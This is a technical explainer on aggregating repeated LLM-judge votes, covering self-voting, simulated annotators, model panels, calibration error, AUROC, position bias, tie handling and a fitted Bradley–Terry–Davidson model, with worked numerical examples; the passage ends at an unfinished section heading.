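# Majority votes over repeated LLM judgments as simulated annotators: effects of the number of votes on agreement, coverage and cost

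## LLM judges, human labels and the three ways to collect several votes

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to evaluate text, usually another language model's output. It either scores one output or picks the better of two. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* and gave its usual justification, that human evaluation is the gold standard but is slow and costly.

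The same judge can return different verdicts on the same item. A common remedy is to ask several times and keep the verdict with the most votes, called the majority label, much as a research team pools the labels of several human annotators. The vote share, the fraction of votes for that verdict, serves as a rough measure of confidence. For example, a user might accept a 5–0 verdict but send a 3–2 verdict to a person for review. The number of votes per item is N, and each vote requires another call to a model.

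### What a judge does

In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers, labelled A and B. Zheng and colleagues ask the judge to compare the answers on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, write a short explanation, and end with a fixed code for A, B or a tie, which a program then reads. They also ask it to ignore the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants, but this does not always work.

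One of their items concerns the US Federal Reserve buying bonds. In a follow-up, the user asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. Assistant A repeats itself about the money supply, while Assistant B explains possible effects on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, acting as judge, prefers B, and this verdict from a single call counts as one vote.

A rubric judge instead answers a yes/no question about one output, such as whether a summary is consistent with its source article. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives an example from a benchmark of machine-written summaries. The article follows Migaloo, a white humpback whale, along Australia's east coast, but the summary says a humpback was captured off the Western Isles, which are in Scotland, so the correct label is "inconsistent". Longer rubrics split a complicated output into many such questions.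 For *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of AI research agents, the researchers chose a judge by comparing candidates' judgments with human labels on 402 rubrics.

### What the judge has to match

Many items are less clear than the whale, and people disagree about them, so researchers collect labels from several annotators and take the majority. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, recruited 21 annotators who had passed a qualification test and collected three to five labels for each of 600 chatbot comparisons. They measured agreement as the share of annotators who chose the majority label. If four of five people prefer answer B, the label is B and the agreement is 0.8. With five people and two options, the lowest possible agreement is 0.6, a three-to-two split.

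Raw percentages can flatter annotators when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two people each mark 95% of summaries "consistent", at random. They will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of items without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. An observed agreement of 90% in this example gives a kappa of about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier prefer a relative of kappa, Krippendorff's alpha, because it handles varying numbers of annotators and missing labels, and can count a one-point disagreement on a rating scale as smaller than a three-point one. For both measures, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

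Agreement between human annotators is often well below a kappa of 1. On SummEval, a benchmark where people rate summaries from 1 to 5, Haldar and Hockenmaier cite kappas of 0.49 for crowd workers and 0.41 for experts in their first round. The experts' kappa rose to 0.71 in a second round, still below the 0.8 that Haldar and Hockenmaier treat as the usual threshold for good agreement.

One person's label is a noisy target. Zheng and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare chatbot answers. Two people agreed 81% of the time when both picked a winner, and 63% of the time with ties included. GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% and 66% of the time on the same two measures. The 81% and 85% figures leave out about a third of the comparisons, and those that remain are easier than average. These figures also count GPT-4 as undecided wherever its verdict changed when the two answers swapped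 places.

A rough calculation shows what 81% implies. Assume that each item has a verdict most people would give, and that each annotator independently gives it with probability p. Two annotators agree when both give that verdict or both miss it:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.81, so p ≈ 0.89.

On this assumption, a judge that always returned the majority verdict would match one person's label only 89% of the time. If some items are harder than others, this ceiling is even lower. A judge that matches one person's labels 85% of the time may therefore agree with the majority more often than that, because some of its apparent errors are the annotator's mistakes.

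For this reason, "human agreement" should ideally mean agreement with a majority of several people. Zheng and colleagues instead measure agreement with a randomly chosen individual. Jung and colleagues define their target as the majority, but the chatbot dataset in their main experiments has only one label per item, so the "majority" there is one person. They used the 600 items with several labels in a separate analysis.

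### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. Temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1.

If a judge's next token is A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, about seven in ten calls return A at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the weights become 0.49 and 0.09, so A comes up 84% of the time. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so every call should return A. When the judge writes an explanation before its verdict, chance affects every token of the explanation, and two calls can produce explanations that support opposite verdicts.

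Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of this variation in practice, but not all. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier test-retest studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

The leftover variation comes from the way companies serve models. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result slightly. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem to batching. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. Batch size can change the order of the additions inside the model, which shifts the probabilities by a tiny amount. That shift is enough to swap the top two tokens when they are nearly tied, and the rest of the text can then diverge. The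 same prompt can therefore produce different answers, and the user can't control the batch size to prevent it.

How often verdicts change on a re-run depends heavily on the judge. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) re-ran four judges ten times at temperature zero, and between 0.13% and about 10% of verdicts flipped. Ayyagari suspects serving effects of this kind but did not isolate them.

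Users of some models can no longer set the temperature to zero. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* has the same entry for that model. Users who choose these models as judges have to accept some variation between calls.

### Self-voting, simulated annotators and panels

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) separates four reasons why two votes can differ: random draws, a preference for whichever answer comes first, sensitivity to the wording of the prompt, and disagreement between judge models. Researchers have built voting schemes around different sources of variation, but people often discuss these schemes as if they were one method.

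**Self-voting** means sampling the same judge several times with the same prompt. It adapts a problem-solving technique to judging. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled many chains of reasoning from one model and kept the most common final answer. With 40 samples per problem, the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on grade-school mathematics rose from 56.5% to 74.4%.

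That result does not necessarily carry over to judging. Wang and colleagues reasoned that correct chains of thought tend to reach the same answer, while incorrect ones are less likely to agree. The correct answer can therefore win the vote with only 40% of the samples if the wrong answers are scattered. A pairwise judge without a tie option has only two possible verdicts, so all its wrong votes on an item agree. If it is right 40% of the time on some item, more votes make the wrong label more likely.

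**Panels** take votes from several different models. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) describes a panel of three smaller models from three companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Each model judged every output independently. The panel voted on correct/incorrect labels but averaged scores from 1 to 5, since three judges often produced no clear majority on that scale. One of the main reasons for using a panel was that a judge tends to favour outputs from its own model family, and repeated calls to that judge would repeat the bias.

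Jung and colleagues introduced **simulated annotators** in a paper released in July 2024 and published at ICLR 2025. They call one model N times, each time with a different set of K labelled examples in the prompt, and ask it to predict how the annotator who labelled those examples would judge the new item. They then average the model's probabilities for each verdict across the N calls. The votes can differ even without random sampling because each prompt contains different examples.

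| Practice | Model | Prompt | What varies between votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-voting | Same | Same | Random sampling and small serving effects |
| Simulated annotators | Same | Same item, different labelled examples | The examples, and so the annotator to imitate |
| Panel | Different | Usually the same | The models and their training |

The difference between the three methods matters most when the vote is unanimous. Five matching self-votes are evidence that one model, given one prompt, strongly favours one verdict. Five matching simulated annotators are evidence that the verdict also holds when the examples change. A unanimous panel is evidence that it holds when the model changes. None of these is the same as five people agreeing, and the vote margin will not reveal an error that all the votes share.

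The terminology in the literature is confusing. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) uses "jury" for both self-voting and panels, but distinguishes "homogeneous" juries, which sample one judge at temperature 0.7, from "heterogeneous" juries, which combine different judges at temperature 0.1. Swapping the order of the two answers between calls is a separate technique, meant to counter a judge's preference for a position, and can be combined with any of the three practices.

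*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, a later paper at ICML 2026, addresses a weakness in the original simulated annotators method, which assumes that higher confidence always goes with a lower risk of disagreeing with people. The paper instead trains a confidence estimator using the diversity among simulated annotators.

### Human agreement, abstention and coverage

Confidence is useful because a judge can abstain, which means leaving an item unjudged when confidence is too low. Coverage is the share of items that receive a verdict, and human agreement is the share of those verdicts that match the human label.

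Consider 100 pairwise items with human majority labels, and a judge that casts five votes on each. The numbers here are invented:

| Vote | Items | Majority label matches the human label |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 40 | 36 |
| 4–1 | 20 | 15 |
| 3–2 | 40 | 26 |

If the judge answers everything, coverage is 100% and human agreement is 77%. If it abstains on the 3–2 items, it answers 60 and matches the human label on 51 of them, so coverage falls to 60% and human agreement rises to 85%. If it accepts only unanimous votes, coverage is 40% and human agreement is 90%.

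The improvement in this example comes entirely from declining to answer, not from more accurate verdicts. The 40 or 60 unanswered items still need a human or a stronger judge. Passing them to a stronger and more expensive judge is called a cascade. Human agreement means little without the coverage beside it, because a judge could reach 100% agreement by answering five easy items and skipping the other 95.

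The user picks a target agreement, say 85%, and looks for the lowest confidence threshold that meets it. This requires a small calibration set of items with human labels. Jung and colleagues used 500 items in their main experiments.

"Coverage" here is the share of items the judge answers. Coverage of 60% means that it answered 60 items out of 100, which may be what the user wants. In statistics, "coverage" can also mean the probability that a confidence interval contains the true value, and a 95% interval is defective if its coverage is below 95%. The two senses are easy to confuse because Jung and colleagues also offer a statistical guarantee that, with a chosen probability (90% in their main experiments), the threshold will meet the target agreement. They report how often it does as the "guarantee success rate" and keep "coverage" for the share of items judged.

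## How a simulated annotator is built

We can use a judge's confidence to decide which items to skip only if it tracks how often the judge is right. The measure of confidence that takes the least compute is the probability the judge assigns to its own verdict in a single call. Another is the confidence the judge states as a number when asked. Jung and colleagues tried both and found them far too high, even with GPT-4-turbo, the strongest judge they used. They developed simulated annotators to try to get a better measure.

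### From labelled examples to a verdict

Most of Jung and colleagues' experiments use five simulated annotators with five labelled examples each, so N = 5 and K = 5. For a comparison of two chatbot answers, the method works like this:

1. Choose five annotators and, for each of them, five comparisons that this person has already judged. The same 25 examples serve for every new item.
2. Write one prompt per annotator. It explains that an annotator chose between two answers, lists the five comparisons with that annotator's verdicts, adds the new item, and asks the model to "predict the annotator's verdict on the given example".
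3. Call the judge once with each prompt. The prompt stops where the verdict should go, so the next token is the verdict. Read the probability of A and the probability of B.
4. Average the five probabilities of A, and do the same for B.
5. Take the larger average. Its verdict is the label, and its value is the confidence.

The five verdicts are the only information about the annotator in the prompt, which does not include details such as age, profession or opinions.

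As a formula, the confidence in the label for a new item x is

c(x) = max over y of (1/N) · Σⱼ p(y | x, Eⱼ)

where y is a possible verdict, Eⱼ is the set of K labelled examples from annotator j, and the sum runs over all N annotators. The label is the y that gives the maximum.

Here is an example with invented probabilities:

| Simulated annotator | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
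| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.37 |

The method returns A with a confidence of 0.63 because it averages probabilities, and two strong preferences for A outweigh three weak preferences for B. If each simulated annotator instead voted for its more likely verdict, B would win 3–2. The method does no random sampling, so the temperature setting has no effect.

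Averaging and counting can give very different confidence even when they give the same label. Suppose all five simulated annotators put the probability of A at 0.60. Counting gives a 5–0 vote for A, a vote share of 1, while averaging gives 0.60, which much better reflects each annotator's weak preference for A.

Averaging also lowers confidence, but only on items where changing the examples changes the verdict. In the table, the five calls have confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.55, which average 0.71. The combined confidence is only 0.63, because the calls favour different verdicts and their probabilities for A and B partly cancel out. When all five calls favour the same verdict, the combined confidence equals the average of the five.

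This requires access to the judge's token probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide. Judges that reason before answering pose a different problem, because their reasoning has usually settled the verdict before they state it. The probability is then close to 0 or 1 and reflects one randomly drawn chain of reasoning, so averaging these probabilities comes close to counting votes.

### Individual, majority and random labels

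If the gain comes from imitating people, it should matter whose labels are in the examples. Jung and colleagues compared three versions:

- **Individual labels ("Ind.").** Each prompt contains the verdicts of one real annotator. This requires a dataset with several labels per item that records who gave which label.
- **Majority labels ("Maj.").** Each example carries the verdict that most human annotators gave. The prompts still differ, because each simulated annotator gets a different set of comparisons. The name is misleading: the majority is in the examples, and the judge's outputs are still averaged probabilities.
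- **Random labels ("Randomized").** The comparisons stay the same, but a coin flip decides each label. The examples therefore contain no information about what anyone prefers.

Majority labels are the practical choice for datasets with one label per item, such as the one in Jung and colleagues' main chatbot experiments.

### Calibration error and ranking

A judge is well calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8, 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.9, and so on. Expected calibration error measures the departure from this. It sorts the items into bands by confidence, compares average confidence with human agreement inside each band, and averages the gaps:

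ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |agreementₘ − confidenceₘ|

where n is the number of items and nₘ is the number in band m. For example, suppose a judge has an average confidence of 0.95 on 60 items and matches the human label on 48 of them, or 80%. On another 40 items, its average confidence is 0.65 and it matches on 24, or 60%. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. Zero is perfect.

Confidence can have a low calibration error and still not be useful for abstention. If a judge is right 72% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.72 on every item, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence can't be used to choose which items to skip. AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct verdicts from incorrect ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5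 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

Real judges can do well on calibration error and badly on AUROC. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, asked Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, to state its confidence in its verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons. The stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.114, about half the 0.234 of the model's plain probability, but its AUROC was 0.450, slightly worse than guessing.

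### How much the labels contribute

Jung and colleagues ran the comparison on AlpacaEval, which contains pairs of chatbot answers, and TL;DR, which contains pairs of summaries. They left out ties and set K = N = 5. These are the results for GPT-4-turbo:

| Source of confidence | AlpacaEval: calibration error | AlpacaEval: AUROC | AlpacaEval: human agreement | TL;DR: calibration error | TL;DR: AUROC | TL;DR: human agreement |
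|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain probability, one call | 0.217 | 0.642 | 72.4% | 0.196 | 0.731 | 76.0% |
| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 | 72.4% | 0.194 | 0.548 | 76.0% |
| Random labels | 0.113 | 0.705 | 72.0% | 0.079 | 0.734 | 77.9% |
| Majority labels | 0.106 | 0.718 | 73.0% | 0.062 | 0.755 | 78.3% |
| Individual labels | 0.095 | 0.723 | 73.4% | 0.039 | 0.755 | 78.8% |

Individual labels cut the calibration error by more than half on AlpacaEval and by four-fifths on TL;DR. Jung and colleagues conclude that simulating diverse preferences helps, and the order of the three versions supports them, but most of the improvement comes from the change in prompting rather than from imitating annotators. On AlpacaEval, the error falls by 0.122 with individual labels and by 0.104 with random ones, so about 85% of the improvement requires no information about people. On TL;DR, the share is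 about 75%.

The random-label version differs from the plain call in three ways: it adds examples, it asks for a prediction about an annotator, and it averages five calls. Jung and colleagues did not test these changes separately, so it is unclear which of them matters. Averaging would help any overconfident judge whose verdict depends on the examples, for the reason given above. Examples with random labels might also lower the judge's confidence, since about half of them contradict the label it would have chosen.

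The results for ranking are more mixed. On AlpacaEval, random labels account for about 78% of the improvement in AUROC. On TL;DR, they account for 0.003 of the 0.024 improvement, about an eighth, so most of that small gain depends on real labels. Ranking matters for abstention because setting the confidence threshold on human-labelled items can correct for general overconfidence but not for a bad ordering.

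One likely reason individual labels do only slightly better than majority labels is that five examples rarely show what is distinctive about a person. If one person matches the majority about 89% of the time, as Zheng and colleagues' data imply, then 56% of the individual prompts (0.89⁵) would contain exactly the same labels as the majority prompts. Prompts for annotators who disagree more often would differ more, but five labels are still very little evidence. The results also have no margins of error, so gaps as small as the one between 0.106 and 0.095 deserve little weight.

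The method helped weaker judges more. On AlpacaEval, GPT-3.5-turbo's calibration error fell from 0.293 to 0.058, and its agreement with humans rose from 64.4% to 69.4%. For Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, the error fell from 0.374 to 0.075 and agreement rose from 61.8% to 68.4%. Both ended up with lower calibration error than GPT-4-turbo on that dataset, though they were less accurate. Jung and colleagues ran the random and majority versions only with GPT-4-turbo, so the results don't show how much the weaker judges gained from real labels.

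### Comparison with 20 chains of thought

Jung and colleagues also sampled 20 chains of thought per item from Mistral-7B, all with the same prompt, and derived confidence from them in four ways. They averaged the verdict probabilities that followed the chains. They measured how many words the chains had in common, on the theory that the chains overlap more when the judge is confident. They used a second model to group chains with the same meaning and counted the groups. They also computed semantic entropy, which combines such groups with the likelihood of each chain.

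| Source of confidence, Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval: calibration error | AlpacaEval: AUROC | TL;DR: calibration error | TL;DR: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain probability, one call | 0.374 | 0.457 | 0.306 | 0.613 |
| Average probability after 20 chains | 0.292 | 0.527 | 0.275 | 0.637 |
| Word overlap between chains | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.459 | 0.520 |
| Number of meaning groups | – | 0.513 | – | 0.545 |
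| Semantic entropy | – | 0.572 | – | 0.650 |
| Five simulated annotators, individual labels | 0.075 | 0.632 | 0.103 | 0.654 |

The dashes mark measures that do not run from 0 to 1 and so have no calibration error. Averaging over 20 chains is the closest of the four to self-voting. It reduced the plain call's calibration error by 22% on AlpacaEval and 10% on TL;DR, while five simulated annotators, which write no reasoning, reduced it by 80% and 66%. The chains also agreed with humans less often than the simulated annotators did, at 63.6% against 68.4% on AlpacaEval and 66.9% against 69.6% on TL;DR. For ranking on TL;DR, however, semantic entropy did about as well as simulated annotators.

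Jung and colleagues also report that the best of these methods does worse than random labels, but the comparison is unfair because their random-label results come from GPT-4-turbo and the chains from Mistral-7B. Results from a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 are also weak evidence of how much reasoning can help a judge. Today's models reason far better, and 20 of their chains might give more information about which items are hard.

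### Tests on later models

Jung and colleagues' three judges all date from 2023–24. Two papers from 2026 report smaller benefits from simulated annotators with later models.

*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* keeps K = N = 5 and reports AUROC for five open-weight judges, from Mistral-7B to Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, on four datasets. Its "Random Annotator" baseline selects one annotator at random and puts that annotator's preferences in the prompt. These labels are real, unlike Jung and colleagues' random labels, though the two are easy to confuse. The baseline shows how one simulated annotator performs without averaging, a comparison missing from the original experiments.

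One simulated annotator did almost as well as five. Across the 20 combinations of judge and dataset, using five instead of one changed AUROC by between −0.020 and +0.021, with an average gain of about 0.004. Adding one annotator's examples to a plain call raised AUROC more, by about 0.027 on average, but about four-fifths of that gain came from one dataset, HH-RLHF, where people judged answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. With Qwen2.5-72B on that dataset, AUROC was 0.554 for the plain call, 0.637 with one simulated annotator and 0.647 with five. Perhaps the examples helped because they showed how these annotators weighed helpfulness against harmlessness. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots on their own questions, the same judge's AUROC was 0.754 for the plain call, 0.752 with one simulated annotator and 0.751 with five.

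These results concern only ranking. Averaging may still improve calibration, which the paper does not report. The newest judge in the paper, GPT-OSS-120B (an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025), appears only as the last judge in cascades, without separate confidence scores.

The paper's trained confidence estimator, a small neural network, beat simple averaging in all 20 combinations using the same annotator examples. With Qwen2.5-72B on AlpacaEval, its AUROC was 0.706, compared with 0.610 for averaging. The network's input is the judge's probability under every non-empty subset of each annotator's examples. Five examples have 31 such subsets, so five annotators require 155 calls per item. Training the network also requires about 3,000 additional examples for each dataset.

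Badshah and colleagues tested a modified version of the method on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. They drew five examples per prompt from a pool of 50 and told the model to act as an impartial judge, as is usual, instead of asking it to predict an annotator's judgment. They also measured confidence as the majority verdict's share of the votes, so with five votes and two possible verdicts it can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

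This version had a lower calibration error than the plain probability, but also a lower AUROC, in all six combinations of judge and benchmark across three benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench, the error fell from 0.234 to 0.182 and AUROC fell from 0.704 to 0.600. Counting probably explains part of the drop in AUROC, because it gives many items exactly the same confidence. A cleaner comparison, in which the judge sees each pair twice with the answers in opposite orders, supports this. Averaging the two calls' probabilities gave better calibration and ranking than counting their verdicts, for all four judges on all three main benchmarks.

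Averaging two calls with the answer order swapped also ranked items better than five simulated annotators in all six combinations, with well under half as many calls. That comparison favours the two calls, since only they used averaging. When Badshah and colleagues counted votes for both methods, swapping the order still ranked items better in five of six combinations, while simulated annotators had lower calibration error in five of six. For these judges, swapping the answer order seems to be a better way to detect unreliable verdicts than varying the examples.

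## How several votes become one label

Suppose a judge can answer A, B or tie, and is called nine times on one item. A majority vote labels the item A whether A beats B by 5–4, by 9–0, or by 4–3 with two ties. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025) argues that this discards the strength of the evidence. The vote share keeps part of it as a confidence score, but the label stays A even where a tie might be the better answer.

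### The same votes under different rules

The simulated annotators method averages verdict probabilities, so B can win despite a 5–4 majority for A if the four verdicts for B have much higher probabilities than the five for A.

An average score assigns each vote a number, such as +1 for A, 0 for a tie and −1 for B, and takes the mean. The 5–4 split and the 4–3 split with two ties both average 0.11, so the score reflects the size of the lead but not the number of ties. Rounding to the nearest verdict gives a tie in both cases, even though the 5–4 split contains no tie votes.

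The median is the middle of the nine numbers when they are put in order, so the label is A only if more than half of all the votes are for A. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, uses the median of three judges' scores so that one unusually strict or lenient judge can't move the result. For scores of 1, 1 and 0, the median is 1 and the mean is 0.67, a score that no judge gave.

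A fitted model uses human-labelled items to learn which label each split of votes usually corresponds to for a particular judge and task. The last row of this table uses Dadkhahi and colleagues' model for Chinese–English translation, explained below.

| Rule | 5–4 | 9–0 | 4–3 and two ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (vote share) | A (0.56) | A (1.00) | A (0.44) |
| Average verdict probability | Depends on the probabilities | A | Depends on the probabilities |
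| Average score, rounded | Tie (0.11) | A (1.00) | Tie (0.11) |
| Median score | A | A | Tie |
| Fitted model (probability of A) | A (0.51) | A (0.85) | Tie (0.49) |

### Why the mean usually beats the mode

A single call already contains a distribution, because the judge assigns a probability to every possible score or verdict. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mean of that distribution with its mode, the most likely value. On MT-Bench and RewardBench, a benchmark of answers where one is known to be better, the mean did better in 92 of 120 comparisons.

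Most of the difference between taking the mode and taking the mean comes from ties. Suppose a judge scores two answers separately. It gives the first a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and the second a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 6 with probability 0.4. The mode is 7 for both, so the answers tie, but the means are 7.4 and 6.6, so the first answer wins.

Averaging sampled scores has the same effect. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had GPT-5.4 score four answers to each question in RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. Using the mean of eight scores per answer instead of a single score cut ties from 20.4% to 4.5% of questions and raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%.

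That gain depends heavily on the fact that they mark every tie as wrong. If each tie were between the right answer and one other, and a coin flip settled it, one score per answer would reach 81.9% and eight would reach 83.8%, a gain of about two points instead of ten. This is the most generous assumption for ties, so someone who breaks ties at random would probably gain between two and ten points.

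Chain-of-thought reasoning makes the mean and mode almost coincide, because the reasoning usually settles the verdict and leaves nearly all the probability on one option. Dadkhahi and colleagues, whose judges all reason first, found that weighting votes by their probabilities added little, so they use plain counts.

Averages also did well in tests that varied the prompt or the judge. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2026) collected votes from paraphrases of the same judging prompt. On three datasets, the average vote correlated better with human scores than the majority vote did, though a rule requiring more than half the votes to agree did best. Liu, James and colleagues (*JudgeMoE*, 2026) found that expected scores usually beat the single most likely score across several families of small judges.

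For a panel of judges, Liu and colleagues combine the judges' full probability distributions before computing a score. They multiply probabilities instead of adding them, which favors scores the judges agree on but lets a single judge nearly rule out a score by giving it a very low probability. If two equally weighted judges give a score probabilities of 0.6 and 0.001, the ordinary average is 0.30 and the geometric mean is 0.02. In their main test, six equally weighted judges had a rank correlation with human scores of 0.304, below the 0.341 of the best single judge in each setting. Weights learned from human labels raised the correlation to 0.383, but the improvement over the best single judge became statistically significant only when they added six more settings.

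### Tied votes

A verdict of "tie" is different from an evenly split vote. Four votes for "tie" mean that the judge considers the answers equal, while a 2–2 split means that it prefers A and B half the time each. An odd number of votes prevents a tie for first place when there are two possible verdicts, but not when there are three. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models sorted sentence pairs into three classes. On one set of 1,000 items, the panel split 3–3–3 on four items and 4–4–1 on seven.

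Tied votes need a tie-breaking rule, which is often arbitrary. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* uses a fixed scrambling function of the item number and the votes, so that a re-run gives the same label. The human labels also had ties, even with 100 annotators per item. Two labels tied for first on 28 of 3,000 items, and the dataset's software chose between them by the order in which it stored the labels.

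Other researchers choose a rule with some meaning. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, labels an item "tie" when its eight judges produce no clear winner. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has a panel of four, so there are two middle scores. It reports results for both, which at least shows how much the choice between them affects the results.

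Users can also forbid tie votes, but this makes the judge more sensitive to the order of the answers. Dadkhahi and colleagues showed gemini-2.5-flash 336 pairs of translations that people had rated as equal, each pair in both orders. Without a tie option, the model chose the first translation 385 times and the second 287 times. With a tie option, it chose the first 220 times and the second 199 times, and declared 253 ties.

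How often a judge votes for a tie depends on the wording of the prompt. Across three prompts for the same translations, gemini-2.5-flash's tie rate ranged from 12.4% to 37.6%. Two tie votes out of nine may therefore be weak evidence that two translations are equally good under one prompt and strong evidence under another.

### Why half the calls should reverse the answers

Adding votes does not remove a judge's preference for one position, but putting each answer first in half the calls cancels it out. Suppose a judge would choose the better answer 60% of the time if order had no effect, but whichever answer comes first gains 20 percentage points. If the worse answer always comes first, it wins 60% of the votes, and a larger N makes the wrong label more likely. If each answer comes first in half the calls, the worse answer wins 60% of the votes in one half and 20% in the other, or 40% overall.

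This bias varies greatly between judges. *Reliability without Validity* measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50% for 21 judges. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B.

The direction of position bias can change with the task. When Yagubyan called GPT-4o-mini repeatedly on 29 questions, the answer shown first won the majority vote on 21. *BayesJudge* (2026) found the opposite on machine-written summaries. Of 329 comparisons where GPT-4o-mini's choice depended on the order, it chose the second position both times in 273. A fixed correction for favouring the first answer would have made the summary results worse, but judging each pair in both orders works whichever position the model favours.

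Making an equal number of calls in each order requires an even N, which makes tied votes possible again. A common solution with two calls, used in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), is to record a win only if the same answer wins in both orders, and a tie otherwise. As *WARP* (2026) points out, judges with a stronger position bias then produce more ties, so a high tie rate may reflect the judge's bias more than the quality of the answers.

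Averaging the probabilities before choosing a label avoids many of these ties. If an answer has a probability of 0.95 when shown first and 0.45 when shown second, the two verdicts conflict, but the average is 0.70, so the answer wins. In one of Wang, Zhang and Choi's comparisons, averaging the probabilities from the two orders before deciding raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%.

Splitting the votes evenly between the two orders needs no extra calls. Dadkhahi and colleagues compared twelve votes in one order with six in each. On English–German translation, the average error (on a scale explained below) was 0.58 for either order alone and 0.55 for the balanced votes. On Chinese–English translation, balancing reduced the error only slightly, from 0.533 for the better order to 0.527.

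### A model fitted to the vote counts

Statisticians have fitted models to noisy labels since at least 1979, when Dawid and Skene estimated each annotator's error rates and the most likely true labels together. Dadkhahi and colleagues' method, published at ICML 2026, instead uses human labels to correct the votes of one judge. It reduces the votes on an item to two numbers:

s = ½ · ln[(votes for A + 1) / (votes for B + 1)]

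t = ln[(tie votes + 1) / (N + 1)]

The margin s is positive when A leads, negative when B leads and zero when they are level. The tie feature t rises towards zero as the share of tie votes grows. Adding 1 to each count avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

The method turns these numbers into probabilities with a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the chance that one competitor beats another from the difference in their strengths. Davidson added ties to that model in 1970. With u = β·s and η = η₀ + γ·t, the probabilities are

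P(A) = eᵘ / Z, P(B) = e⁻ᵘ / Z, P(tie) = e^η / Z

where Z is the sum of the three numerators. The parameter β controls how much a lead counts, η₀ sets how common ties are in general, and γ controls how much tie votes count.

Dadkhahi and colleagues fit the three parameters on a calibration set by minimising a penalty called the discrete ranked probability score. For an item with human label A, the penalty is P(B)² + (P(B) + P(tie))², so probability placed on B adds more to the penalty than probability placed on a tie. The penalty changes smoothly with the parameters, which makes it much easier to minimise than the number of wrong labels.

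The final step is to pick the label with the lowest expected error. Confusing a tie with a win counts as an error of 1, and choosing the wrong winner counts as 2. Labelling an item A therefore has an expected error of 2·P(B) + P(tie), and labelling it a tie has an expected error of P(A) + P(B). The first is smaller only if P(A) is above ½. So the label is A if P(A) exceeds ½, B if P(B) does, and a tie otherwise. This is the median again, applied to corrected probabilities instead of raw votes.

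For Chinese–English translation, the average fitted values were β = 0.87, γ = 0.56 and e^η₀ = 0.47. With these values, a 5–4 split gives A a probability of 0.507, just enough to make the label A. A 4–3 split with two ties gives 0.490 for A, 0.404 for B and 0.106 for a tie. The label is then a tie, even though that is the least likely outcome, because a tie can never be wrong by more than 1. Other parameter values within the range that Dadkhahi and colleagues report would make the 5–4 split a tie as well.

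The method needs few human labels. The main experiments used 5% of each dataset for calibration, usually 50 to 100 items, and larger calibration sets helped very little. But parameters fitted on translation generally worked poorly on RewardBench 2 and vice versa, so a new kind of task needs its own labels.

### Why majority voting got worse with more votes

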